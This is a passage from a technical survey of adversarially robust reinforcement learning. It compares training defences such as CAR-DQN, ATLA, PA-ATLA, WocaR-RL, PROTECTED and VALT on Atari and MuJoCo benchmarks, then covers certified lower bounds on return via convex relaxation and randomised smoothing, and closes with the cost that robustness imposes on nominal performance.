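In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption and instead restrict the adversary to observations that have the same optimal action as the true state. They argue that this restriction makes a negligible difference in complex tasks, and they extend the method to PPO and MuJoCo. The restriction excludes the same difficult cases, including perturbations that change what an image shows. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used such perturbations to defeat existing defences in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement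 Learning*.

Even if the optimal policy is robust, an ordinary DQN that tries to learn it is easy to fool. Li and colleagues trace this to how training measures error. For example, suppose the states lie along a line of length 1, and a network prefers the correct action everywhere except in 50 gaps, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.02 apart. The network is wrong in only 0.5% of states, so its average error can be tiny. But every state is within 0.01 of a gap, so an adversary that can shift the observed state by up to 0.01 can always cause a mistake.

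Controlling the largest Bellman error removes such gaps. The Bellman error is the difference between Q and the result of one Bellman update to Q. If its size is at most e everywhere, Q is within e/(1−γ) of the optimal values everywhere. Li and colleagues prove that a small average Bellman error does not guarantee that Q is close to the optimal values everywhere.

The largest error over all states is impossible to compute, so their method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), approximates it from batches of experience. For each transition i, it finds

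eᵢ = max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of | rᵢ + γ max over a′ of Q(sᵢ′,a′) − Q(ŝ,aᵢ) |.

The environment moves on from the true state, so the target comes from the true transition, and the network has to match that target at every allowed observation. The loss is an average of these errors, weighted in proportion to exp(eᵢ/λ). At λ = 1, errors of 1, 2 and 4 receive weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The loss has no separate smoothness penalty, but minimizing it still requires smoothness in the values, rather than in the action probabilities.

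The next table shows scores under PGD at 1/255 for the versions trained with convex relaxation. The RADIAL-DQN scores are from Oikarinen and colleagues, and the rest are from the 2024 CAR-DQN experiments.

| Game | DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 22 | 1,232 | 1,350 | 1,357 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 44,960 | 44,445 | 48,230 |

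CAR-DQN's lead on RoadRunner is less than two standard errors, and on the other games it does about as well as RADIAL-DQN. Its advantage is clearer when training uses the gradient search. Under attack, CAR-DQN then scored 43,286 on RoadRunner, compared with 20,482 for SA-DQN, and 33.7 on Freeway, compared with 23.4.

Li and colleagues also trained agents to minimise only the average Bellman error at the true states, and these agents scored 0 on RoadRunner under attack. Agents trained to minimise the worst error over nearby observations, with all transitions weighted equally, scored 36,760. Adding the unequal weights raised the score to 48,230. Most of the protection therefore came from checking nearby observations, which SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN also do.

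## Does training against a learned observation adversary do better?

Smoothness penalties stop a network from overreacting to small changes in its input, but a policy can fail under false observations even when no network is at fault. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two causes of failure. One is a fragile network that extracts the wrong information, as when slight pixel noise makes an agent playing Pong misjudge the ball's position. The other is an intrinsically weak policy, whose plan has no margin for error.

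They demonstrate intrinsic weakness on a small grid, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a target and loses 1 whenever it enters a trap. They calculate the optimal policy exactly and store it as a table with one action per cell. The agent reaches the target without interference, but if an adversary may show it a neighbouring cell in place of its own, it repeatedly enters traps and never arrives. Smoothing cannot solve this, because requiring neighbouring cells to have the same action would force the same action on the whole grid, and the agent could only walk in a straight line.

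### The adversary's problem and the agent's problem

Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy means solving an ordinary MDP, as the theory of SA-MDPs had already established. The adversary's actions are the observations it shows the agent, and it receives −r when the agent receives r. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore train the adversary just by running the policy, without access to the network's weights or gradients.

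A learned adversary can plan ahead, unlike an attack that looks for the most harmful observation one step at a time. On HalfCheetah, the Robust Sarsa attack left a standard PPO agent barely moving and cut its return from 7,117 to 489. The learned adversary made the agent run backwards, for a return of −660.

The agent's problem is harder than in RARL, where the agent observes the true state and a fixed adversary is just part of the environment. A fixed observation adversary hides the true state, so the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which the best policy generally depends on past observations and actions.

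The three-state task from the previous section shows how much memory can help. None of the memoryless policies considered there earned more than 61 from state 1. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can move once, remember that it has moved, and then stay in state 2, which earns it 100 whatever the adversary shows.

On the grid, Zhang and colleagues used a planning program to find a policy with eight memory states. This policy earned nearly the full reward against the same adversary, but they did not train a new adversary against it, so it may have weaknesses of its own.

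### Alternating training

Planning programs of this kind cannot handle tasks as large as those in MuJoCo. Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains a network for each player instead and repeats two updates:

1. Hold the adversary fixed. The agent acts on perturbed observations, and PPO updates its policy from the results.
2. Hold the agent fixed. The adversary sees the true state and proposes a perturbation Δ. The algorithm adds Δ to the state, projects the result onto the budget and shows it to the agent. PPO then updates the adversary using the negated rewards.

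If each component of the observation may change by at most ε, the projection clips each component of the proposed change to between −ε and ε. For example, if ε is 0.075, the true reading is 0.40 and the adversary proposes adding 0.20, the change is clipped to 0.075 and the agent observes 0.475.

The agent's policy is an LSTM, so the agent can use earlier observations to check whether the current one is plausible. Its value estimate also uses the perturbed observations, because training on the true states gave worse results. The full method, ATLA-SA, adds a smoothness penalty to the agent's loss. Training against the adversary targets weaknesses in the agent's plans, while the penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Convex relaxation takes a lot of computation for an LSTM, so ATLA-SA computes the penalty with two steps of Langevin search.

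ATLA has no proof of convergence, and its alternating updates can cycle, as they can in RARL. Zhang and colleagues report that training still converged reliably on all four of their tasks.

### Returns on four MuJoCo tasks

For each method, they trained 21 agents and selected the one with median robustness under four simpler attacks. They then attacked that agent in six ways. For one of these, the learned attack, they trained 100 to 200 adversaries per agent, each with different settings. The table gives each agent's lowest average return across the six attacks.

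| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO trained on gradient attacks | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness penalty) | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA, no memory | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| PPO with LSTM | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA-SA | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

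Training against a learned adversary was not enough by itself to beat SA-PPO. The paper's text states that ATLA without memory outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in the paper's own results it scores below SA-PPO on all four tasks. Adding an LSTM clearly helped when combined with the adversary, but gave little protection without it. Even with both, ATLA beat SA-PPO only on Hopper and Walker2d, by margins that are small compared with the spread between episodes.

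The full combination, ATLA-SA, did best in every environment. On Ant, adding the penalty raised the return under attack from 716 to 3,765. However, the experiments did not include an LSTM trained with the penalty but no adversary, so it is unclear how much of ATLA-SA's advantage on Ant and HalfCheetah comes from the adversary and how much from combining the LSTM with the penalty.

The evidence for the adversary is better on Hopper, where Zhang and colleagues also tried increasingly strong penalties on SA-PPO. None of them matched ATLA, and the strongest made the agent much worse at the task itself. On the three smaller tasks, ATLA trained for 5 million steps, while PPO and SA-PPO trained for 2 million. All methods trained for 10 million steps on Ant.

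### An adversary that plans in action space

ATLA's adversary has to choose a value for every component of the observation, which means 111 numbers per step on Ant and a whole image on an Atari game. The agent's action has only 8 components on Ant, and an Atari player has at most 18 possible actions. Because false observations do harm only through the actions they cause, an adversary can plan in the smaller space of actions.

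Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divide the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director is a reinforcement learner that sees the true state and decides which action the agent should be tricked into. The actor is a search procedure that finds the observation within the budget that brings the agent's action closest to that target:

ŝ = argmin over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(ŝ) − â‖,

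where â is the director's target. The agent acts on ŝ, and the director learns from the negated reward. For a finite set of actions, they proved that an optimal director, together with an exact actor, produces the worst possible adversary. The actor needs access to the agent's network, which is no obstacle during training.

Sun and colleagues call their attack PA-AD, and their defense, PA-ATLA, alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD adversary. Under a PA-AD attack on Ant, PA-ATLA's return was 2,986, compared with 220 for ATLA-SA and −1,296 for SA-PPO. PA-ATLA also had the highest return on the other three tasks, but under the attack that ATLA uses in training, it scored slightly below ATLA-SA on all four. Sun and colleagues report that PA-ATLA needed fewer training steps than ATLA.

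### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training an adversary takes experience that the agent could otherwise use to learn the task. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which replaces the adversary with a second critic that estimates the agent's return under the worst attack.

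For each state, the algorithm first works out which actions an adversary could cause. Call this set A_adv(s). The critic then learns from the target

r + γ min over a in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′,a).

Suppose a car's policy steers 10 degrees in the next state, and permitted changes to the observation can move that to anything between 7 and 13. If the critic values 10 degrees at 50 but 13 degrees at 30, the target uses 30. With repeated updates, the values of earlier states also reflect the damage from later attacks, so the agent learns to avoid places where a small error would do a lot of damage.

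With the exact set, the update is a contraction that converges to the true worst-case value. In practice, convex relaxation may give too large a set, which makes the estimate too low. For continuous actions, gradient descent may miss the minimum, which makes the estimate too high. The trained critic can therefore guide learning, but its estimate is not a proven bound.

WocaR-RL trains the policy with the ordinary loss, a term that favours actions with a high worst-case value, and a smoothness penalty. It weights the smoothness penalty in each state by the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values there. In Pong, a state with the ball close to the paddle gets a high weight because a wrong move loses the point. Removing these weights reduced robustness on HalfCheetah, and adding them to SA-PPO improved robustness.

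The method needs no extra interaction with the environment and can reuse old experience. Liang and colleagues report that, compared with ATLA and PA-ATLA, it took half as many steps and half the training time on the three smaller MuJoCo tasks, and three-quarters as many steps and 32% less time on Ant. It also works with DQN, where alternating training takes a lot of computation. On the Atari game BankHeist, with perturbations of 3/255 and the PA-AD attack, WocaR-DQN scored 754, RADIAL-DQN 508 and SA-DQN 489. WocaR-DQN took about 18 hours to train, one hour more than RADIAL-DQN and roughly half as long as SA-DQN.

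They also compared how the trained Walker2d agents move. The PA-ATLA agent hops on one leg, which they suspect is a sign of overfitting to its training adversary. The WocaR-RL agent lowers its body, which looks more stable against disturbances in general.

### Choosing among several policies during deployment

Each of these methods trains a single policy, which the agent uses whether or not it is under attack. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces PROTECTED, which instead trains a small set of policies and lets the agent choose among them as it acts.

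The gorge example with the unreliable sensor shows what such a set might contain. Suppose dry and icy days are equally likely, and the adversary either leaves the sensor's readings unchanged or swaps them.

| Policy | Return, correct readings | Return, swapped readings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the sensor | 7.25 | 5 |
| Do the opposite | 5 | 7.25 |
| Always take the ledge | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Always go round | 6 | 6 |

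An agent prepared for the worst always takes the ledge and gets 6.25. An agent that can tell from its returns whether the readings are swapped can get close to 7.25 in both cases. It never needs the "always go round" policy, because always taking the ledge does better against either adversary. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every adversary. The first three policies in the table are non-dominated.

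PROTECTED builds its set one policy at a time. Each new policy trains with an adversary that looks for an attack under which the new policy does much better than every policy already in the set, rather than simply minimising the agent's return. Training can stop when the largest improvement over the existing policies that the adversary finds is below some threshold δ.

During deployment, the agent picks a policy at random at the start of each episode. It gives policy i a probability proportional to

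exp(η × estimated total return of policy i so far),

where η controls how fast the agent adapts. It divides each observed return by the probability of having picked that policy, so that rarely used policies get a fair estimate. For K policies, T episodes and H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average loss relative to the best fixed policy is at most

2H √(K log K / T) + δ.

With 5 policies, 800 episodes and 1,000 steps, the first term is about 200 out of a possible 1,000. In the experiments, the agent usually identified the best policy within 800 episodes, so it adapted faster than this bound suggests. But hundreds of episodes may be far too many for a machine that a single fall would break.

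Liu and colleagues also proved that some tasks need at least 2ᴴ policies to come close to the best response to every attack. But on the MuJoCo tasks, three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods under PA-AD, and the main experiments used five. The table gives returns under PA-AD. Its SA-PPO row comes from experiments by Sun and colleagues.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
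|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 856 | 1,042 | 2,512 | −1,296 |
| ATLA-SA | 1,232 | 1,224 | 2,576 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 2,521 | 2,248 | 3,840 | 2,986 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2,579 | 2,722 | 4,269 | 3,164 |
| PROTECTED | 2,896 | 5,803 | 4,411 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED's lead on Hopper and HalfCheetah is small compared with the spread between episodes. Its lead on Walker2d is large, but the agent also walked much better without an attack, so only part of the gain is due to defence. An appendix gives lower medians for PROTECTED, 4,239 on Walker2d and 4,273 on Ant. These match the figures for the best WocaR-PPO agents exactly, including the standard deviations, so they are probably copying errors.

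To test whether choosing among policies during deployment explains PROTECTED's gains, Liu and colleagues applied the same selection rule to a set of ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-PPO agents. On Ant, this set had a return of 3,246 under PA-AD, barely more than WocaR-PPO alone, so most of PROTECTED's advantage there must come from the policies it trains.

PROTECTED was also tested on Ant against attacks that switch on and off. In one test, PA-AD alternated with periods of no attack, in cycles of 100 to 1,000 episodes. In another, the attack could start or stop every 50 episodes, with a probability of 0.2 to 0.8. PROTECTED had a higher average return than two earlier methods throughout, and the probabilities it assigned to its policies shifted as the attack came and went. However, it already did better than those methods on Ant both with and without an attack, so its higher return here may not come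 from switching between policies. Comparing it with the best single policy from its own set would show how much that switching adds.

Training PROTECTED takes about twice as long as training PA-ATLA or WocaR-PPO. The first policy trains for 2.5 million steps, or 5 million on Ant. Each later policy starts from the previous one and trains for half as many steps as the first, so five policies take 7.5 million steps, or 15 million on Ant.

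### A virtual adversary and a retest in 2025

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) also avoids training a separate attacker. Its method, VALT (virtual alternative training), works with SAC, which learns from stored experience. When the adversary shows the agent ŝ in state s, it gains exactly what the agent loses, so VALT can use the agent's own critic to evaluate both players.

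VALT replaces the worst adversary with a softer one, which shows ŝ with probability proportional to

exp(−V(s,ŝ)/α),

where V(s,ŝ) is the agent's expected return if it observes ŝ in state s. QARL's adversary chooses forces by the same kind of rule. One version of the method, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to imitate this distribution. Another, VALT-EPS, mixes random observations with the worst one that a gradient search can find.

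Nakanishi and colleagues compared VALT with the earlier methods under eight attacks, including learned ones. The table gives the median agent's lowest average return and the range of training steps across the four tasks.

| Method | Steps (millions) | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PPO* | | | | | |
| Smoothness penalty | 5–10 | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 10–20 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 3,504 | 2,408 |
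| PA-ATLA | 10–20 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 3,235 | 2,700 |
| WocaR | 2–10 | 1,575 | 3,791 | 1,566 | −637 |
| *SAC* | | | | | |
| No defence | 0.5–3 | 2,979 | 337 | −51 | −1,953 |
| Smoothness penalty | 0.5–3 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 2,026 | 68 |
| Alternating training | 5.5–13 | 3,198 | 1,343 | 1,823 | −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 0.5–3 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 4,647 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 0.5–3 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 3,584 | 2,757 |

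For PPO, ATLA took twice as many steps as the smoothness penalty and beat it on three tasks but lost on Ant. For SAC, alternating training beat the penalty only on Hopper, where even undefended SAC did nearly as well. Nakanishi and colleagues suspect that alternating training suffers because the two learners have to improve at carefully matched rates. VALT avoids this problem and needs far fewer steps, but SAC with the penalty alone scored highest on Walker2d, and PPO with the penalty scored highest on Ant.

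VALT's performance also depends on how often the agent sees perturbed observations during training. On Ant, VALT-SOFT failed when all its training observations were adversarial, because the agent became too pessimistic. An even mix of true and perturbed observations generally worked well. Attack strength matters too, since *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that overly weak attacks produce little robustness.

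## Can a lower bound on return under attack be proved?

An experiment shows only how an agent performs against the attacks tested, and a stronger attack may do more damage. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can push the return below a given value. The SA-MDP bound on lost return is a certificate in principle, but it is often larger than the whole range of possible returns, so researchers have looked for tighter bounds.

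### Certified actions and certified returns

An action certificate guarantees that the agent chooses the same action in a given state for every observation within the budget. A return certificate guarantees that the return stays above some number.

If every action in an episode has a certificate and the environment has no randomness, the return has one too, because the attacked episode is identical to the original. This argument fails if even one action can change. Suppose the agent at the gorge takes the ledge whatever its sensor reads. Halfway across, it has to step left around a rock, and a false reading can make it step right and fall. The certificate for the choice of the ledge is correct, but the return drops from 10 to −20. In longer tasks, a changed action may not be fatal, but it leads to states that the original episode never visited, where the agent's actions have no certificates.

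Liang and colleagues describe an agent with two paths home, both free of rocks. One passes close to a bomb, where a slight change of direction ends the trip. A bound on how much each action can change does not show which path is safer.

Requiring a certificate for every action can also be too strict. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out that a Pong agent could make many wrong moves while the ball is far away and still win.

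### The lowest Q-value over the possible states

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, which adds a safeguard to a trained DQN. The DQN trains on correct observations, and CARRL changes only how the trained network chooses actions (*Neural Network Verification in Control*, 2021). For each action, CARRL computes a lower bound on Q over all states within ε of the observation, any of which could be the true state, then takes the action with the highest bound.

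Suppose a sensor estimates the probability of falling from the ledge as 0.10, with an error of up to 0.05. An ordinary DQN values the ledge at 7 and takes it. CARRL accounts for every probability from 0.05 to 0.15. Over that range, the ledge's value falls from 8.5 to 5.5. CARRL takes the long route because its value of 6 is higher than the ledge's worst case.

CARRL finds the lower limits by convex relaxation, which SA-DQN can also use in training. The relaxation puts linear limits on the output of each ReLU unit in the network. A ReLU unit outputs its input x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If x lies between −1 and 3, for example, the output is at least 0, at least x, and at most 0.75(x + 1).

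A follow-up, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), also bounds how much Q-value the agent loses by not knowing the true state. In the example, the agent loses at most 2.5, which happens if the true fall probability is 0.05.

In CartPole, where the maximum return is 200, random observation noise lowered a DQN's return from 199 to 141. With CARRL at ε = 0.05, the return under the same noise was 180. This experiment tested random noise, not a worst-case attack.

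CARRL guarantees a lower bound on the network's estimate of Q, which may be wrong. A DQN trained on correct observations also estimates the return when later observations are correct, so the lower bound on Q is not a lower bound on the return under continued attack. The method also needs a finite set of actions.

### Adding noise to every observation

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers. Researchers first used it for image classifiers. The classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, and the certificate depends on how often each answer comes up. If an attacker shifts the image by a Euclidean distance of B, the noisy images before and after the shift still overlap. An answer that had probability p before the attack has a probability of at least

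Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

afterwards, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.9, this is 0.78 at B = 0.5σ, 0.61 at B = σ and 0.24 at B = 2σ.

Kumar and colleagues' method, Policy Smoothing, adds fresh noise to each observation before the policy receives it. The budget B applies to the whole episode:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … ) ≤ B,

where δ_t is the perturbation at step t. The adversary can therefore save its budget for the moments when the ball is near the paddle. This budget is hard to compare with the per-pixel budgets of the Atari experiments. Shifting every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by 1/255 is a Euclidean distance of about 0.33, and doing so in 100 images uses a budget of 3.3.

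### Why an adaptive adversary breaks the argument

The classifier bound does not apply directly to an episode, even if all its observations are treated as a single long input. The bound assumes that the attack shifts the distribution of the noisy inputs without changing its shape. In reinforcement learning, an adversary can learn about the noise from the agent's actions. For example, it can push the second observation one way if the agent's first action suggests that the noise pushed the first observation upwards, and the other way if not. The second perturbation then depends on the first noise value, so the noisy observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution.

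Kumar and colleagues prove that the same formula holds. They first show that an adversary gains nothing by acting at random, because at least one of its random choices does as much harm as their average. They then work backwards from the last step. Once everything before a step is fixed, the noise at that step is an ordinary Gaussian, and the worst damage depends only on the length of the perturbation, not its direction. They can therefore move the remaining budget one step earlier without changing the bound. Repeating this puts the whole budget on one number in the first observation. Such an attack does not adapt, so the classifier formula applies.

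The formula gives the worst case over all tasks and policies with the same p. A one-step task in which the first observation determines the outcome reaches that worst case. On a particular task, another attack may be stronger than using the whole attack budget on the first observation.

In a win-or-lose task, p is the probability of winning. For other tasks, the method applies the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible return. Suppose a smoothed agent earns 200 in 90% of episodes and 50 in the rest, for an average of 185. At B = σ, it still earns 200 with probability at least 0.61, so its average return under attack is at least 50 + 150 × 0.61, or about 142, ignoring sampling error.

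### Certified returns compared with attacks

Kumar and colleagues ran each smoothed agent for 10,000 episodes to compute lower bounds on average return that hold with 95% confidence. They also attacked undefended agents under the same kind of whole-episode budget, using an attack that acts only when a wrong move would lower Q enough. The tasks were CartPole and a version of Pong that ends at the first goal, usually after about 100 steps. On both, the undefended agents' returns under attack fell below the smoothed agents' lower bounds.

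The smoothed agents scored well above that minimum when attacked. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound is loose for these tasks or the attack was weak. The attack may have been weak because the attacker predicts the agent's action by averaging over 128 noise samples, while the agent acts on a single sample that the attacker cannot know in advance.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 goals. The rounds are nearly independent, but the certificate must also hold for a task in which one perturbation ruins all of them. If an agent wins each of 21 independent rounds with probability 90% without an attack, and the adversary uses a budget of σ on each round, the agent still wins each round with probability at least 61%. The total budget is √21 × σ, or about 4.6σ, and for that budget the formula guarantees a probability of only 0.05% for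 each round.

### Actions and returns in CROP

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify both actions and returns for agents that use Q-learning. For actions, CROP averages each Q-value over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. If all Q-values lie between V_min and V_max, this choice cannot change under a perturbation of Euclidean length up to

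r = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ],

where q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that V_min is 0 and V_max is 1.

On the ledge, values range from −20 to 10. If the averages for the two routes are 8.5 and 6, q₁ is 0.95, q₂ is 0.87 and r is about 0.27σ. If the engineer knew only that values lie between −100 and 100, r would be about 0.016σ for the same agent. CROP therefore estimates the range from sampled episodes and clips any value outside it so that the guarantee stays valid. More noise increases the factor σ/2 but usually brings the two averages closer, so the best σ depends on the task.

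CROP gives three bounds on the return when the adversary may perturb each of H observations by up to ε. The first two rely on adding noise throughout each episode. For an agent that wins 90% of episodes with noise alone, and with ε√H = σ (for instance, 100 steps with ε = 0.1σ), the expectation bound subtracts √(2/π) times the range of returns, which guarantees a win rate of only 10%. The percentile bound guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile without an attack, which is a win because the agent loses only 10% of those episodes. CROP's proofs treat the perturbations as a fixed sequence, but Kumar and colleagues' result for adaptive adversaries also covers these bounds, because a limit of ε per step implies a total of at most ε√H.

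The third bound deals directly with the new states that a changed action leads to. At each state, CROP computes how large a perturbation each alternative action would require. It follows every action that is possible within ε, repeats this at the resulting states, and takes the lowest return among all the trajectories. The number of trajectories can grow exponentially. If the adversary can cause either of two actions at each of 20 steps, there may be more than a million. CROP skips branches and reuses earlier results where it can.

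This search requires an environment without randomness, so it can't be used on the Atari games as Kumar and colleagues ran them, with the agent's moves sometimes repeated at random. They added this randomness because an agent in a fully predictable game could memorise a winning sequence and ignore the screen, which would make it immune to false observations.

### What CROP found for trained agents

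CROP evaluated nine training methods, including SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN. On the Atari game Freeway, RADIAL-DQN had the largest certified action radius at every noise level. On Pong, SA-DQN trained with convex relaxation had the largest radius. The radii on Pong rose and fell periodically as the ball moved back and forth.

Training with random noise did not by itself produce strong certificates. On Freeway, agents trained this way hardly gained certified robustness as σ increased, while SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN gained it steadily. Smoothing seems to work best when the underlying policy already tolerates perturbations.

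Wu and colleagues also attacked the agents with PGD, and the returns never fell below the certified bounds. For the trajectory search, the bound equalled the attacked return over a wide range of ε, so a better attack or a better proof could not change the result in those settings. On Pong, however, the search gave useful bounds only for small σ and small ε. Some agents with the same return under PGD had very different certified returns, so comparing agents only by their returns under attack can miss differences in what can be proved.

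### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

An average return above some limit may still include disastrous episodes. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead bound

(1/β) log E[exp(βG)], with β < 0,

which is the entropic risk measure with the sign of β reversed. For an agent that earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and wins 90% of the time, this value is 0.84 at β = −1. If an attack with B = σ lowers the probability of winning to 0.61, the value falls to 0.49.

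Their method builds on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023), which bounds the average return by optimisation. Both methods replace the set of allowed perturbations with a larger ball of trajectory distributions. The problem of finding the worst distribution in the ball then has a dual with only two unknowns, which a standard solver can find from sampled episodes. If the absolute changes sum to at most ε, a total-variation ball of radius 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 is large enough. At ε = σ the radius is 0.38.

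The derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues justify this informally, without a proof, by noting that an early perturbation affects everything afterwards. For the two norms they test, however, a result from Kumar and colleagues shows that the bound still holds if the adversary spreads its budget over later steps.

In tests on Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem, moderately risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than risk-neutral training, even when the certificate itself was risk-neutral. On Lunar Lander the bounds improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A possible explanation comes from the maintenance problem, where a risk-averse agent repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so misreading the wear is less likely to change its decision. An agent that is too risk-averse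 wastes money on needless repairs.

The gains were clearest at large budgets, where the certificates guarantee the least. The Lunar Lander experiments used noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and budgets of up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, the certificates guarantee a probability of only 0.3% for an outcome with a 90% probability without an attack. The bounds at larger budgets therefore probably depend mostly on each policy's worst returns.

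### Conditions outside the proof

Smoothing certificates apply only to the agent that acts on noisy observations or averaged Q-values, so removing the noise after testing voids the guarantee. A bound on average return also does not rule out low returns in individual episodes. Kumar and colleagues assume that the adversary can alter each image only once, when it arrives, and cannot change the copy stored in the agent's memory.

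A change that looks harmless can lie far outside the budget. Dimming every pixel of an 84 by 84 image by a tenth of the brightness scale moves the image a Euclidean distance of 8.4, about 25 times as far as shifting every pixel by 1/255. The certificate does not cover such a change, although the agent may still cope with it.

The bounds for perturbed observations also assume that the actions and dynamics are unperturbed. The 10,000 episodes used to compute a smoothing certificate all come from one environment. If the engineer runs them in a simulator and the real machine has more friction, the agent may fall below its certified return even if nobody attacks its sensors.

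## What does robustness cost when nothing is perturbed?

Most defences protect against disturbances that may rarely happen. The rest of the time, only the agent's nominal return (its return in the unperturbed environment) matters. In theory, a robust policy can at best match the nominal return of the nominally optimal policy. Yet in several experiments, defended agents did better than ordinary ones even without an attack, which is possible only if ordinary training fell short of the optimum.

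### When the robust and nominal optima differ

In the ledge example, preparing for a fall probability of up to 0.20 lowers nominal return by 2.5 points, while preparing for one of up to 0.133 doesn't reduce it at all. The designer can also compromise by having the agent take the ledge with probability x. The nominal return is then 6 + 2.5x and the robust return is 6 − 2x, so each extra point of robust return lowers nominal return by 1.25 points.

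Xu and Mannor studied the tradeoff between nominal and worst-case return in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006). If only the rewards are uncertain, their method finds every efficient policy, meaning every policy for which neither return can be raised without lowering the other. If the transition probabilities are uncertain too, the best compromise may depend on the agent's history, which generally makes it intractable to compute.

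For tasks that run indefinitely, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, bound how far apart the two optima can be. They judge a policy by its average reward per step, with rewards between 0 and 1. The uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, and each transition law may move by a total variation distance of at most σ. The bound also depends on the nominal bias span H₀, which is how much more total reward an optimal agent collects if it starts in the best state instead of the worst (or 1, if that is larger). If ρ* is the best nominal average, some nominally optimal policy π satisfies

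ρ* − σH₀ ≤ robust average of π ≤ best robust average ≤ ρ*.

A designer who ignores robustness can therefore still end up with a policy within σH₀ of the best robust one. The same inequalities limit how much reward the best robust policy loses under the nominal law. That law belongs to the uncertainty set, so the policy's nominal average reward is at least its robust average, which is at least ρ* − σH₀. The loss is therefore at most σH₀ per step.

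Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it runs and 0 while it is broken. At full speed it breaks with probability 0.01 per step, and a broken machine is repaired with probability 0.1 per step. Full speed then earns 0.909 per step on average, and H₀ is about 9.1. The operator can also run the machine slowly, which earns 0.85 per step and never breaks it. With σ = 0.01, the worst law raises the breakdown probability to 0.02 and lowers the repair probability to 0.09, so full speed earns only 0.818. The robust operator therefore runs the machine slowly and loses 0.059 per step if the probabilities are not perturbed. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.091.

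The bound can also be far higher than the actual loss. If repairs took 50 steps on average, slow running would be the best choice with or without perturbations, so the robust policy would lose nothing. But H₀ would be 42.5, so the bound on the loss would be 0.425. The theorem also requires that, under every policy and every law in the set, the agent ends up circulating among the same states wherever it starts.

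Robustness can also cost data. Suppose an agent learns from simulator samples and must come within Δ of the best robust average. Yang and colleagues prove that if Δ is well below σH₀, the number of samples per state and action must be of order

(min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²)/Δ²,

where H_σ is the bias span of the robust problem. Ordinary learning needs on the order of H₀/Δ². If both spans are 100 and σ is 0.05, the robust problem takes about six times as many samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The extra term disappears if the designer can accept an error well above σH₀.

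### Returns without an attack

The next table gives average nominal returns from the experiments in which Zhang and colleagues introduced the smoothness penalty. The last two columns differ in how training searched for the worst observation.

| Task | Ordinary | Penalty, Langevin | Penalty, relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PPO* | | | |
| Hopper | 3,168 | 3,523 | 3,704 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,912 | 4,487 |
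| Humanoid | 5,271 | 6,624 | 6,401 |
| *DDPG* | | | |
| Ant | 1,487 | 2,186 | 2,254 |
| Hopper | 3,302 | 3,068 | 3,128 |
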